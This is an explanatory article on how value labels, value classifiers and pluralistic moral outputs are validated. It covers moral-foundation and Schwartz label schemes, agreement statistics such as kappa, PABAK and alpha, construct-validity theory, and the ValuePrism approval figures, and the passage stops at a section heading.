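# How value labels, value classifiers and pluralistic moral outputs are validated

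## What value labels are and what is claimed for them

A value label is a tag that links a piece of text, or a situation described in text, to a named value, moral foundation, right or duty. A researcher might tag a tweet about injured pets with "care", or a sentence about national defence with "societal security". People label thousands or tens of thousands of items by hand. Value classifiers (automatic methods ranging from word lists to large language models) then label far more text than anyone could read. Some developers also build systems that present several values or viewpoints in one answer, called a pluralistic output, instead of giving a single verdict.

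Researchers usually support their labels by reporting agreement, the degree to which annotators gave the same item the same label. To judge whether high agreement shows that the labels measure plural values, we need to know what the labels are, how people produce them and what a reader may take them to mean.

### Three label schemes

In psychology, Moral Foundations Theory holds that moral judgment rests on several distinct kinds of intuition. The original list has five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (often called purity). Each pairs a virtue with a vice, such as care with harm or loyalty with betrayal. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) labels 16,123 Reddit comments using a revised list that splits fairness into equality (the same treatment and outcomes for everyone) and proportionality (reward according to merit). Its coding guide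 labels the tweet "please remember to watch for frightened lost injured pets" as care because the writer asks others to look after the animals. A text can receive a label without using any moral vocabulary. For example, the guide counts a fan's vow to stick with a team through every defeat as loyalty, though the fan never uses the word.

The other main scheme comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose *Basic Human Values* treats values as the criteria people use to evaluate actions, people and events. It identifies ten values that people in all cultures recognize: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle in which neighbouring values share a motivation and opposite values conflict. A later version divides the same circle into 19 values. *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*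 (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) uses a finer set of 54 values, grouped into 20 categories. One argument in its dataset, that austerity will help to reduce a country's deficit, is annotated with the values "have no debts", "have a stable society" and "be responsible".

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser scheme of values, rights and duties. Values are goods or ideals that people pursue, rights are claims they hold against others, and duties are obligations they owe to others or to society. The scheme has no fixed list of labels, so each situation gets whatever labels seem to fit. For "Telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", the labels include honesty, which opposes the act, and the friend's well-being, which supports it.

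The other schemes can miss the conflict in that white lie. The taxonomy of Kiesel and colleagues puts "be honest" and "be helpful" in the same category, "benevolence: caring", so an annotator can record the conflict with the 54 values but not with the 20 categories. The moral foundations are little better suited to the case. A coder would probably mark care for the friend's feelings, but would have to stretch "cheating" or "betrayal" to cover the lie.

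### Four things a label can mean

Suppose a dataset lists "honesty" next to the white lie. A reader could take that to mean any of four things.

| Reading of the label | Honesty and the white lie |
|---|---|
| The text expresses the value | Doubtful: the phrase describes an act and takes no side |
| The value is relevant to the situation | Yes |
| The value supports or opposes the act | It opposes the act |
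| The annotator holds the value | Unknown |

The same label can be right under one reading and wrong under another. Sorensen and colleagues trained a model, Kaleido, to produce such labels, and one of their published sample outputs is for driving at the maximum speed of the road. Kaleido lists a duty to follow traffic laws, which is plainly relevant, so a check on relevance alone would pass the label. But it also marks that duty as opposing the act, which looks wrong if "maximum speed" means the legal limit.

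The values a post expresses are harder to separate from the values a rater holds, because the evidence for both comes from the same rater. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to rate how strongly posts from real X feeds expressed each of the 19 Schwartz values, and recorded which values the raters held. For 8 of the 19, including achievement, stimulation and personal security, how strongly a rater held the value predicted whether they would see it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read. Another possible explanation is that people who prize achievement notice it more quickly. In either case, a label meant to describe the post partly reflects the rater.

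### From concept to output

Theorists specify a concept, such as honesty, and dataset builders turn it into a definition and an annotation guide. Annotators apply the guide, and someone reduces their answers to a stored label. A classifier learns from the stored labels, and a system then uses its predictions. Errors can enter at any step, and people working on later steps can rarely detect them.

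When theorists split fairness into two concepts, Trager and colleagues illustrated the change with tweets that already had labels. They changed the label on a customer's complaint of fraud by a phone company from "cheating" to "disproportionality", which is little more than a change of name. But they also changed the label on a news tweet about crowds protesting the death of Freddie Gray from "non-moral" to "proportionality". Either the old label was a mistake or the new concept includes cases that the old one left out, and we can't tell which from the label alone.

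Most of the difficulty in defining value labels comes from distinguishing neighbouring values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reserves "stimulation" for excitement, novelty or challenge for its own sake, and excludes learning or trying something new unless excitement is the goal. That line could reasonably be drawn elsewhere. The research team settled on its wording by comparing human labels with those of its language-model judge and correcting the judge's definitions, so the agreement it then reports between humans and the model partly results from that tuning. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), an automatic search for the reference text closest to a sentence about a national defence force returned two definitions, one of societal security (the correct label) and one of personal security. Such searches typically went wrong by confusing a value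 with its neighbour.

An annotation guide sets how much context annotators consider. Annotators of the Reddit corpus saw each comment without the post it replied to. Under the same guide, annotators of tweets treat a retweet as an endorsement and ignore the names of accounts that a tweet addresses. One of the guide's worked examples breaks that last rule. The tweet, addressed to Donald Trump's account, says that immigrants should "obey the law". The label, authority, is reasonable, but the printed explanation is that people should obey the US president, who appears in the tweet only as the account addressed. An annotator trained on this example could learn to give the right label for the wrong reason.

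Trager and colleagues discuss a sentence that calls everything going on with abortion "reprehensible". The label is probably equality if a civil-rights advocate wrote it, and purity if a conservative Christian did. The sentence alone doesn't determine the label, so annotators have to imagine an author, and it therefore matters who the annotators are. The team began with 27 undergraduates, who leaned liberal, and chose five to do most of the annotation, partly based on how consistent their labels were with those of others. This is a reasonable way to exclude careless annotators, but it can also exclude people who consistently read the texts in an unusual way.

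Two teams can turn the same annotations into different labels. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) describes a tweet from an earlier Twitter corpus that three annotators labelled "harm", "care and fairness", and "harm". The Mformer team merges each virtue with its opposing vice, so harm becomes care, and keeps any foundation that at least one annotator chose. The tweet is therefore stored as care and fairness. *MoralBERT* (2024) draws on the same corpus but keeps virtues and vices separate and requires 50% agreement. Under that rule, the tweet is stored as harm alone, because harm has two votes of three while care and fairness have one each.

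A cut-off can also hide the difference between opposing a value and not mentioning it. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) scores texts from 1 to 5, with 1 for a text that denies a value and 2 for one unrelated to it. It assigns the value only at 4 or above, so neither an attack on tradition nor an unrelated text gets the tradition label. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) keeps virtue and vice separate for a related reason, to study how annotators differ over the direction of a moral judgment as well as its subject.

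Rare values are hard for a classifier to learn, but it can achieve high accuracy on them without detecting any. By majority vote, only 323 of the 16,123 Reddit comments concern purity, so a classifier that never answered "purity" would be right about 98% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the classifier finds. The wording of the prompt can also greatly affect this score. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *MoVa* that asking a language model about all the moral foundations in one prompt, instead of one at a time, raised F1 for authority on Reddit comments from 0.21 to 0.43. They used GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since overtaken. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) uses a corpus annotated in nine languages but trains its classifiers on a machine-translated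 English version, so a label may depend on a nuance lost in translation.

**Output.** Although they built Kaleido to display values and not to pass judgment, Sorensen and colleagues show that its labels can yield a verdict. They multiply each value's relevance by its valence (whether it supports or opposes the act) and add up the results:

$$V(a) = \sum_{v} R(v \mid a) \times V(v \mid a)$$

If support counts as +1 and opposition as −1, and honesty and the friend's well-being both have a relevance of 0.9, the white lie scores 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 × (+1) = 0. Deciding which sock to put on first, where no value is relevant, also scores 0, so the sum doesn't distinguish a hard conflict from a choice with nothing at stake. Sorensen and colleagues recover some of this distinction by measuring the entropy of the output, which is high when support and opposition are evenly matched. High entropy tended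 to pick out scenarios that two other datasets mark as ambiguous or controversial.

### Why pluralism makes "the correct label" doubtful

Value pluralism is the view that there are many values and that they do not all reduce to one. Monism holds that they do, so honesty and kindness matter only as far as they serve one fundamental good. If pluralism is right, someone who tells a white lie may give up something of real worth even when lying is the better choice. Pluralism differs from relativism, which holds that no moral system is more correct than another, and from political pluralism, which concerns the benefits of diversity and of spreading power among groups in a democracy. A pluralist can still call a label wrong. For example, economic well-being has no evident bearing on that lie, so an annotator who marks it as relevant has probably made a mistake.

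Under pluralism, an item need not have exactly one right label, because several values may apply at once. In the test portion of the news and manifesto corpus that *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) uses, 7,402 sentences express at least one Schwartz value, and 901 of those, about one in eight, express more than one. Chen and colleagues accordingly let a text take no label, one label or several. Forcing annotators to choose a single label can create disagreement. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), annotators had to pick the most prominent of the ten values in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, and the two annotators for each text agreed only 62.4% of the time. Yet for 95.0% of the texts, at least one of them picked the value that two language models had jointly selected when the texts were constructed. Many of the disagreements probably come from texts with two defensible answers,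 but each annotator could report only one.

People may also differ about which values apply, even when they can mark as many as they like. Epstein and colleagues describe two raters who could each score all 19 values for a post in which an American football player thanks his fourth-grade teacher. One stressed the importance of thanking those who inspire us, which the researchers read as dependability and caring. The other wrote that the post "is about his success", which the researchers read as achievement. Pluralism removes the usual reason for assuming that one of them must be wrong, though it does not prove that both are right.

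### Who uses the labels, and what a wrong one costs

Social scientists use value labels to compare groups and communities. Epstein and colleagues cite work that applied a classifier to Reddit and found a strongly negative stance towards conformity in vegan and anti-monarchist forums. If a classifier's errors are random, they mostly make real differences between groups harder to detect. Errors that are more common in one group's way of writing are worse, because they can make groups appear to differ when they don't.

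Epstein and colleagues propose that designers of social media feeds could use the labels to rank posts by the values a user cares about, or to audit which values an existing ranking amplifies. They warn that the same labels could serve targeted persuasion. A user who asks for more posts about caring could also be shown the football player's post, even if they read it as a story about success. The feed would then follow someone else's reading of the post, and the user would see no explanation for why it appeared.

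Model developers use labelled text to train language models and to grade their moral judgment, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong grade. Chen and colleagues print an argument that homeschooling should be banned because it denies children life skills and contact with their peers. The human label includes "tradition" and the model's does not, so the model is marked down, although it is hard to see what in the argument appeals to tradition. A developer who trained a model on many such items would teach it the annotators' habits. Wrong labels matter more for a system that is meant to show users several values at once. If its training labels left honesty off a white lie, it would present the lie as simple kindness.

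## How agreement between annotators is measured

The simplest way to compare annotators is percentage agreement, or raw agreement, which is the share of items to which they gave the same label. It includes matches that happen by chance. For example, two people who tossed coins to decide whether each post expresses loyalty would agree on about half.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two annotators. If $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

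$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

We calculate $p_e$ from how often each annotator used each label. It is the proportion of items on which we would expect them to match if they had assigned labels at random at those same rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level (about what the coin-tossers would score) and negative for agreement below chance.

### Rare labels

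Most value labels are rare, and for rare labels the correction for chance is very large. Suppose two annotators check 1,000 posts for purity.

| | Second annotator: present | Second annotator: absent |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: present | 20 | 25 |
| First annotator: absent | 25 | 930 |

The two annotators agree on 950 of 1,000 posts, so raw agreement is 0.95. Each marks purity as present in 45 posts, or 4.5%, so chance agreement is 0.045² + 0.955² ≈ 0.914. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914) ≈ 0.42.

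That can look unfair to annotators who differ on only 5% of the posts, so some researchers also report a prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. For two annotators and a yes-or-no label, PABAK sets chance agreement at 0.5 however rare the label is, which gives 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90. PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale, so the many posts in which neither annotator sees purity inflate it in the same way. If the second annotator had never used the label, the two would agree on the 955 posts that the first annotator left untagged. PABAK would then rise to 0.91, while kappa would fall to 0.

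*Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives* (Weber, Mangus and colleagues, 2018) lists an earlier analysis of children's television with perfect agreement on fairness and loyalty but a chance-corrected score of 0 on authority and purity. For each of the last two, at least one coder had marked the foundation as absent everywhere. Kappa can also be undefined. For *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, two annotators checked 202 rewritten scenarios for relevance to the originals, and both gave every one the same answer. Chance agreement was therefore 1, which makes the formula divide zero by zero.

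It's best to report the full table of counts, with kappa beside it. From the counts, a reader can work out agreement on each answer separately. In the purity example, agreement on "present" is 2 × 20 / (2 × 20 + 50) ≈ 0.44, and agreement on "absent" is about 0.97. The 0.44 matters more to people studying purity, because they will mostly look at posts that carry the label. Reporting PABAK as well gives a rough idea of how much the label's rarity lowers kappa, but it shouldn't replace kappa. Kappa is also hard to compare across datasets. With the same 50 disagreements on a label that applied to half the posts, kappa would be 0.90.

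### More annotators and partial credit

Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to three or more annotators. For each item, it uses the share of annotator pairs that agree. If two people mark a tweet as care and a third doesn't, one of the three pairs agrees. It estimates chance agreement from how often the whole group used each label, so the same people don't have to label every item.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

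$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between annotators, and $D_e$ is the disagreement we would get by shuffling their labels at random across items. Alpha works even when some annotators skip some items. It also lets researchers decide how much each kind of disagreement counts. On a scale from −2 to +2, they might square the differences, so that +1 against +2 counts as 1 and −2 against +2 counts as 16. They could also count a disagreement between neighbouring Schwartz values as smaller than one between opposite values, though they would have to justify the distances they chose.

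Weighted versions of kappa give partial credit for near misses, which can change the score substantially. *MAVEN* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used three models that read both images and text to score 1,157 media items from −2 to +2 on each of six social values, such as peace and democracy. Agreement among the models was 0.29 by Fleiss' kappa, which treats all mismatches alike, but 0.52 by a weighted kappa that penalizes large gaps more than small ones. For development, the two figures were 0.24 and 0.62, probably because the models often agreed on whether an item supported development but differed over how strongly. A reader who sees only one figure therefore needs to know which version of kappa was used.

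### Agreement in the moral foundations corpora

Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues collected 35,108 tweets on seven topics for *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*. At least three of 13 trained undergraduates labelled each tweet. Across all the foundations, Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.16 to 0.38 depending on the topic, and PABAK from 0.20 to 0.52. The figures for individual labels vary much more. In the selection below, the third column counts the tweets that at least half of their annotators gave the label.

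| Tweets | Label | Tweets with the label | Fleiss' kappa | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech sample | Purity | 6 of 4,961 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Baltimore protests | Authority | 17 of 5,593 | −0.01 | 0.85 |
| Black Lives Matter | Authority | 276 of 5,257 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| All Lives Matter | Non-moral | 1,744 of 4,424 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Hoover and colleagues seem too generous when they conclude from the adjusted figures that agreement is "reasonably high". For the authority label, the adjusted figure (PABAK) is 0.85 in the Baltimore tweets, even though annotators did no better than chance. It is only slightly higher, at 0.90, in the Black Lives Matter tweets, where annotators clearly shared some idea of what authority looked like.

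Kappa can be low even when a label is common. About 39% of the tweets about All Lives Matter (a slogan people used in response to Black Lives Matter) count as non-moral, but kappa for that label is only 0.02. This means the annotators barely agreed beyond chance on which tweets had any moral content.

Trager and colleagues describe a similar pattern in their Reddit corpus, where most kappas are low and the adjusted values (PABAK) are medium to high. A label as rare as purity will almost always have a high PABAK. Two annotators who each tagged a random 2% of the comments would reach 0.92.

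Both teams could probably have reported higher agreement. They trained annotators to be consistent but told them not to use shortcuts to match others at the expense of their own judgment. In their view, pushing for agreement can inflate it artificially and hide real variation in how people read moral language. Epstein and colleagues also found low agreement outside moral foundations, among people rating Schwartz values in posts on X.

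### One dataset, four agreement figures

The Russian-language study *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* gives several figures for how often the two annotators of each text agreed with each other and with the label that two language models had agreed on. Its 1,000 texts are the 100 highest-scoring for each of the ten values.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| At least one person picked the models' label | 95.0% |
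| Both people picked it | 61.1% |
| An individual choice matched it | 78.1% |
| The two people matched each other | 62.4% (kappa 0.582) |

All four figures come from the same 2,000 choices, two for each of 1,000 texts. Both people chose the models' label on 611 texts, exactly one did on 339, and neither did on 50. That makes 2 × 611 + 339 = 1,561 choices that match the models' label, or 78.1%. The two people agreed with each other on 624 of the 1,000 texts, made up of those 611 and 13 more where both chose the same other value. The ten values are about equally common, so chance agreement is about 0.10, and kappa is (0.624 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 0.58.

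The 95.0% is high mainly because the models' label counts as supported if it matches either person's choice. If each person independently matched the label 78% of the time, at least one of them would match it on about 95% of texts, and both would on about 61%. The 95.0% fairly indicates whether someone would find the label a natural reading, but it would be misleading as an estimate of how often a new annotator would choose that label.

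Even the kappa of 0.582 is probably higher than it would be for ordinary Russian posts. The two models agreed on only 14,516 of the 43,165 texts they both labelled, so about two-thirds were excluded before anyone saw them. The remaining texts were likely to be clearer.

Twenty other language models then labelled the same texts. Their first choice matched the reference label 68.3% of the time, and the reference label was among their top three choices 89.2% of the time. In 50.9% of the errors, the model chose a value next to the reference value on the Schwartz circle. That share would have been 24.4% if the errors had been random, given how often each model used each label.

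Many of these confusions were mostly in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. They seem to have treated concern for everyone as care for particular people. They also tended to label tradition as conformity, and conformity as security. But they often confused stimulation and hedonism in both directions.

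Kappa doesn't show the direction of errors, which can matter more than their total. Universalism was the reference label for 10% of the texts, but the models used it in only 5.8% of their answers. A researcher who used them to compare online communities could therefore underestimate how much people in some communities care about universal welfare. The size of the problem varies by model, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labeled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence.

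These results warrant caution for two reasons. The models saw only the names of the values, while the human annotators had definitions and examples, so some of the confusion may come from the names. The reference labels also originally came from language models. But the eight most consistent confusions all remained when the researchers kept only the 611 texts on which both people had agreed with the label.

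### Why some studies report much higher agreement

Zhao and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa between 0.757 and 0.878 for their human annotators, depending on the value, and between 0.855 and 0.934 with partial credit. Even the lower range is far above anything in the Twitter corpus, but the annotators were unusually well prepared. To build the dataset, eight people reviewed labels that the three models had already produced, discussed the difficult cases and settled on a consensus. The team then measured agreement by having the same eight people score 600 of the items again, independently and without seeing the models' labels. They had already reviewed these items and may have remembered some of the group's decisions. The high kappa therefore shows that this group could apply its scoring rules consistently, but it is weaker evidence that eight newcomers would do the same.

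In the earlier review stage, people approved labels instead of choosing them. The reviewers changed 15.6% of the models' labels, but we can't tell how many of the other 84% or so they would have chosen from a blank form, because an annotator may accept a label that seems reasonable without thinking of the alternatives. The 91% approval that Sorensen and colleagues report for their model-written values, rights and duties has the same limitation.

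Annotators also agree more easily on some texts than on others. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, two people marked which Schwartz values each of 240 texts expressed and whether the text favoured those values. Their kappa was about 0.81. GPT-4o had written the texts as advice, from a prompt that defined the values, so they probably express values more openly than a typical Reddit comment does. ValueJudge, the language-model judge built for the study, scored lower against human labels, at about 0.62.

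Forcing annotators to choose one value could lower agreement, but it explained little of the disagreement in Weber and colleagues' data. Their coders named both a main and a secondary moral foundation for each news article. When the team counted a pair of coders as agreeing if either choice matched, average alpha rose only from 0.10–0.14 to 0.14–0.18. Forcing a single choice may matter more for short texts that clearly express two values.

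Training improved agreement less than Weber and colleagues expected. For the main foundation of an article, the average kappa between pairs of coders was 0.20 among 19 students from year-long honours seminars, 0.15 among three research assistants with moderate training, and 0.13 among about 225 students who had completed one hour of training online. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because the seminar students were also more motivated and the groups coded different numbers of articles. Still, agreement among the seminar students was low even though both their motivation and their training should have raised it.

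Earlier studies of moral foundations had mostly reported reliabilities between 0.73 and 1.00. Weber and colleagues suspect that the coders in those studies were not fully independent. Such coders often belong to the research team, discuss unclear cases together and repeat reliability tests until they pass, so they may learn to predict each other's answers as well as to recognize the foundations. Weber and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and they acknowledge that news articles are harder to code than stories with clear heroes and villains. They think their own coders judged more independently because all of them trained through an online platform.

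They also tried a simpler task, in which coders highlighted the passages related to one assigned foundation. The team then checked whether the wording of each highlight was closest to other highlights for the same foundation. In the first trial, 23% to 35% of highlights met this test, depending on the foundation and the training, compared with about 20% for a random guess among five foundations. The team calls this agreement acceptable. However, beating chance is a much easier standard than the alpha of 0.8 that researchers usually ask for, which the team's earlier coders did not reach.

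## Why agreement does not establish that a value has been measured

High agreement shows that annotators apply a label in the same way, but not that the label identifies the value it names. Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests, which could give consistent scores while nobody knew what the scores measured. They call the missing property construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures its concept and supports the interpretation people give it.

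Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as an attribute, such as anxiety proneness, that researchers postulate in people and assume shows in their test performance. No single behaviour settles whether someone is prone to anxiety, so a researcher who claims that a test measures anxiety proneness must say what else should be true if the claim is right, and then check. Cronbach and Meehl call these expected relations, taken together, a nomological network.

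In Cronbach and Meehl's worked example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety proneness, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The scores also correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is. They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, although they should if the test measured ambition. Anxiety is therefore the better interpretation. Even so, Cronbach and Meehl want researchers to state how far a test measures its construct, rather than conclude that it simply "is valid".

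Value labels usually describe texts rather than people. Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner (2023), in *ValiTex*, adapt construct validity to measures based on text. They ask researchers to give a theoretical explanation of how the concept should appear in text, examine how the model and its output behave, and compare the results with independent information. In their checklist, the theoretical explanation is recommended for all seven types of method they cover, but a pilot study of whether human coders agree is optional.

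### Two accounts of validity

Messick (1987), in *Validity*, argues that construct validity is the only type of validity. To justify a test, researchers need evidence and an account of consequences, both for how people interpret the scores and for how they use them. Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, faults the older division into content, criterion and construct validity for neglecting the social consequences of using scores. On this view, validity belongs to an interpretation or use of a score, not to a test in isolation.

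Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the test results.

The two accounts differ when a good instrument is put to a bad use. Suppose a classifier detects caring in posts very accurately, and a company uses it to find kind people and target them with fake charity appeals. For Messick, those consequences bear on whether the use is valid. For Borsboom and his co-authors, validity depends only on whether the classifier measures caring, and the fraud is a separate wrong. The accounts also differ when good evidence supports a false interpretation. For Messick, validity depends on how well the evidence supports the interpretation, so a researcher could reasonably have accepted it. On Borsboom's causal account, the test was never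 valid, however good the evidence looked.

Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study the processes by which an attribute affects the scores, rather than its relations with other attributes, which Cronbach and Meehl would study. For value labels, this would mean finding out what in a post leads an annotator to tick "loyalty". A researcher could rewrite the post to remove the loyalty but keep most of the wording, and see whether the tick disappears too.

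On either account, agreement is not enough to show that a value has been measured. It is at most one piece of the evidence Messick asks for. On the causal account, it suggests that something leads annotators to the same answers, but the cause need not be the value itself.

### The argument from agreement

To get from a high kappa to a claim about values, a reader needs an argument like this:

1. Annotators agree about which posts deserve the label "loyalty".
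2. The best explanation is that they all respond to one property of the posts.
3. That property is loyalty.
4. So the label measures loyalty.

The third premise fails if annotators share a misreading. For example, someone might comment "Real patriots, these guys" under a news story about soldiers who sold secrets. The annotators of the Reddit corpus saw comments without the posts they replied to, so they would probably all take this one as praise. They would agree because they were all responding to the comment's apparent meaning instead of its actual one. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar case in which a test seems to measure mathematical competence, but many errors come from students misreading the questions. They recommend watching how people arrive at their answers, which agreement scores can't show.

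A shared background can have the same effect. The label for Trager and colleagues' sentence about abortion, for example, depends on who annotators imagine wrote it. Five liberal students who all picture a civil-rights advocate will agree on equality, while five conservative Christians who picture someone like themselves may agree just as well on purity. Each team could report an excellent kappa, and readers could not tell from either figure that another team would label the sentence differently.

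Annotators can also agree because they respond to particular words. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts contain a word such as "traitor" or "team". Of these, 40 express loyalty, and another 60 posts express it without any of the words. If two annotators label a post as loyalty whenever it contains one of these words, they will agree on all 1,000 posts, and their kappa will be 1. But only 40 of their 100 loyalty labels will be right, and they will miss 60 of the 100 posts that express loyalty. A classifier trained on their labels could learn the same rule and score perfectly against those labels.

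Annotators can agree because their guidelines dictate the answer. The rule that a retweet counts as an endorsement is a sensible way to keep labels consistent, and annotators who follow it will agree about whether a bare retweet of a patriotic slogan expresses loyalty. Their agreement does not show whether people who retweet slogans endorse them. Cronbach and Meehl give a similar warning that "high internal consistency may lower validity". If a test of dominance consists of the same narrow question worded in 20 ways, the answers will match closely, but the test will miss most of what dominance is.

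When annotators approve suggested labels instead of choosing their own, their agreement partly reflects what the form showed them. This is another explanation for agreement that competes with premise 2.

Despite these objections, agreement is still some evidence that a label tracks a value. The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it gets stronger as researchers rule out other explanations. They can include posts that use a value's typical words without expressing the value, or the reverse, recruit annotators with different backgrounds, or give half of the annotators a blank form. If annotators still agree under these conditions, the evidence is much stronger. It is stronger still if quite different methods also agree, which psychologists call convergent evidence.

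### Why unreliable labels are still a problem

A defender of agreement scores can reply that reliability is necessary even if it isn't sufficient. If a measure gives different answers each time, it can't correlate strongly with anything, including the value it is supposed to measure. The attenuation formula makes this exact:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}$$

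Here $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of the variation in each that isn't random error. Suppose loyalty labels have a reliability of 0.64 and a loyalty questionnaire has a reliability of 0.81. Even if both measured exactly the same thing, we would expect a correlation of only 0.72 between them, which is the square root of 0.64 × 0.81. An observed correlation of 0.36 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.36 / 0.72, or 0.50.

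This is a good reply and a reason to keep reporting agreement. But the formula gives only the maximum correlation a label can have with the value, not the actual correlation. The two annotators who followed loyalty words were perfectly reliable, so the formula allowed a strong correlation with loyalty, but their labels didn't have one.

The ceiling is also less strict than a low kappa might suggest, because researchers can average over many annotators. If one annotator's ratings have reliability $r$, the average of $k$ annotators has reliability

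$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Even with $r = 0.20$, the average of ten annotators reaches a reliability of 2 / 2.8 ≈ 0.71. This holds only if the annotators' errors are independent, because averaging does not remove a misreading they share. Shared errors can even push an observed correlation above the ceiling that reliability supposedly sets, for example when the same people write the labels and fill in the questionnaire and bring the same habits to both.

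### Whether low agreement refutes validity

The attenuation formula treats disagreement as error. That makes sense if the label describes something fixed, such as whether a post mentions a parent, but less sense if the value depends partly on the reader. Birkenmaier and colleagues note a consensus among specialists in content analysis that a text has no single meaning to be found, because readers bring different knowledge and cultural backgrounds to it.

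In the earlier example, one reader took the football player's thanks to his teacher as caring and another took it as achievement. If ten people labeled many such posts, and five always chose caring while the other five always chose achievement, only 20 of the 45 possible pairs of readers would agree, a raw agreement of 44%. If all ten then gave the same answers a month later, the label would be perfectly reliable as a measure of what a post expresses to a given reader, even though it fails as a measure of what the post expresses regardless of who reads it.

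Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Researchers therefore have to say what they mean by a construct before anyone can judge the evidence, and for value labels they also have to say whose reading of the value counts.

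Not every low kappa can be attributed to differences in readers' perspectives. Anyone who claims that a value depends on the reader should be able to show that readers repeat their own answers, and preferably to predict which readers will differ. If the ten readers had changed their answers at random after a month, perspective would not explain their disagreement. Low agreement is therefore strong evidence against a label meant to hold for every reader, but much weaker evidence against one meant to describe a particular reader's response.

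### ValuePrism: what 91% approval means

Kaleido, a model that labels situations with values, rights and duties, is a good test case because Sorensen and colleagues checked both the model and its training data in many ways. The training data, ValuePrism, contains 218,000 values, rights and duties. In 2023 they had GPT-4 write these for 31,000 situations that people had typed into a public demo of an earlier moral-judgment model.

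Three crowdworkers then checked the output for a tenth of the situations. All three approved 91% of the values, rights and duties. But individual crowdworkers approved 97% of what they saw, and if each had approved items at random at that rate, all three would still have approved about 91% of them (0.97³ ≈ 0.91). Fleiss' kappa was 0.04. Sorensen and colleagues correctly reply that kappa is often low when answers are very lopsided. But here it also means that if one crowdworker rejected an item, the chance that another would reject it too was only about 7%, compared with 3% for any item.

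The 91% therefore supports the claim that crowdworkers found few of GPT-4's suggestions unacceptable, but it gives almost no information about which suggestions are bad. The same is true, slightly less strongly, of the labels for whether a value supports or opposes the act. Crowdworkers marked 95% of these labels as correct. At that rate, chance alone would produce unanimous approval for 86% of the labels. The actual figure was 87%, with a kappa of 0.12.

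The form also made items easy to approve, although its instructions were suitable for catching nonsense. Crowdworkers gave a single yes or no on whether each item was "relevant, sensible, and reasonable". They were told to consider whether someone else could find the explanation reasonable even if they disagreed with it, and that it was fine to find no bad examples.

In a second study, 613 Americans said whether they personally agreed with 683 of the claims. On average they agreed with 81%, but agreement varied widely between claims. Everyone agreed that preventing theft can promote personal responsibility, while only 8% agreed that a tenant might owe a landlord a tip out of a "duty of gratitude". An annotator could still approve the claim about tipping as reasonable, because the form only asked whether someone might think it.

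### Why people rarely report missing values

After judging a list, the crowdworkers could tick a box to say that a value, right or duty was missing and type in what it was. They did so 0.35% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 missed little.

Crowdworkers may have reported missing values for only 0.35% of the lists because missing values are hard to notice. According to the paper, GPT-4 was used because producing a comprehensive list of values for a situation is much harder than checking one, and GPT-4 gave broader lists than people usually do. If so, crowdworkers would rarely suggest missing values even when several were missing. They were also looking at a finished list, which directs attention to what is on it, and each suggestion took extra effort. If crowdworkers notice and report a missing value one time in 50, a reporting rate of 0.35% would mean that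 17.5% of the lists lacked something important.

The result was very different when participants in the study of 613 people were asked directly whether they had opinions or perspectives that the claims hadn't represented. They reported one 30% of the time. This figure overstates how often values were missing, because many answers only said "Yes" and others, such as "do what is correct", don't name a value. The question also covered more than values, since an opinion about an act needn't be a new value. The true share of incomplete lists could lie almost anywhere between the two figures.

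A better check would be for researchers to deliberately remove a value, such as honesty from the list for a white lie, and count how many people notice. That would show how strongly a reporting rate of 0.35% supports the claim that the lists are complete. Researchers could also ask people to write their own lists before they see the model's.

### Why a null result doesn't show that groups agree

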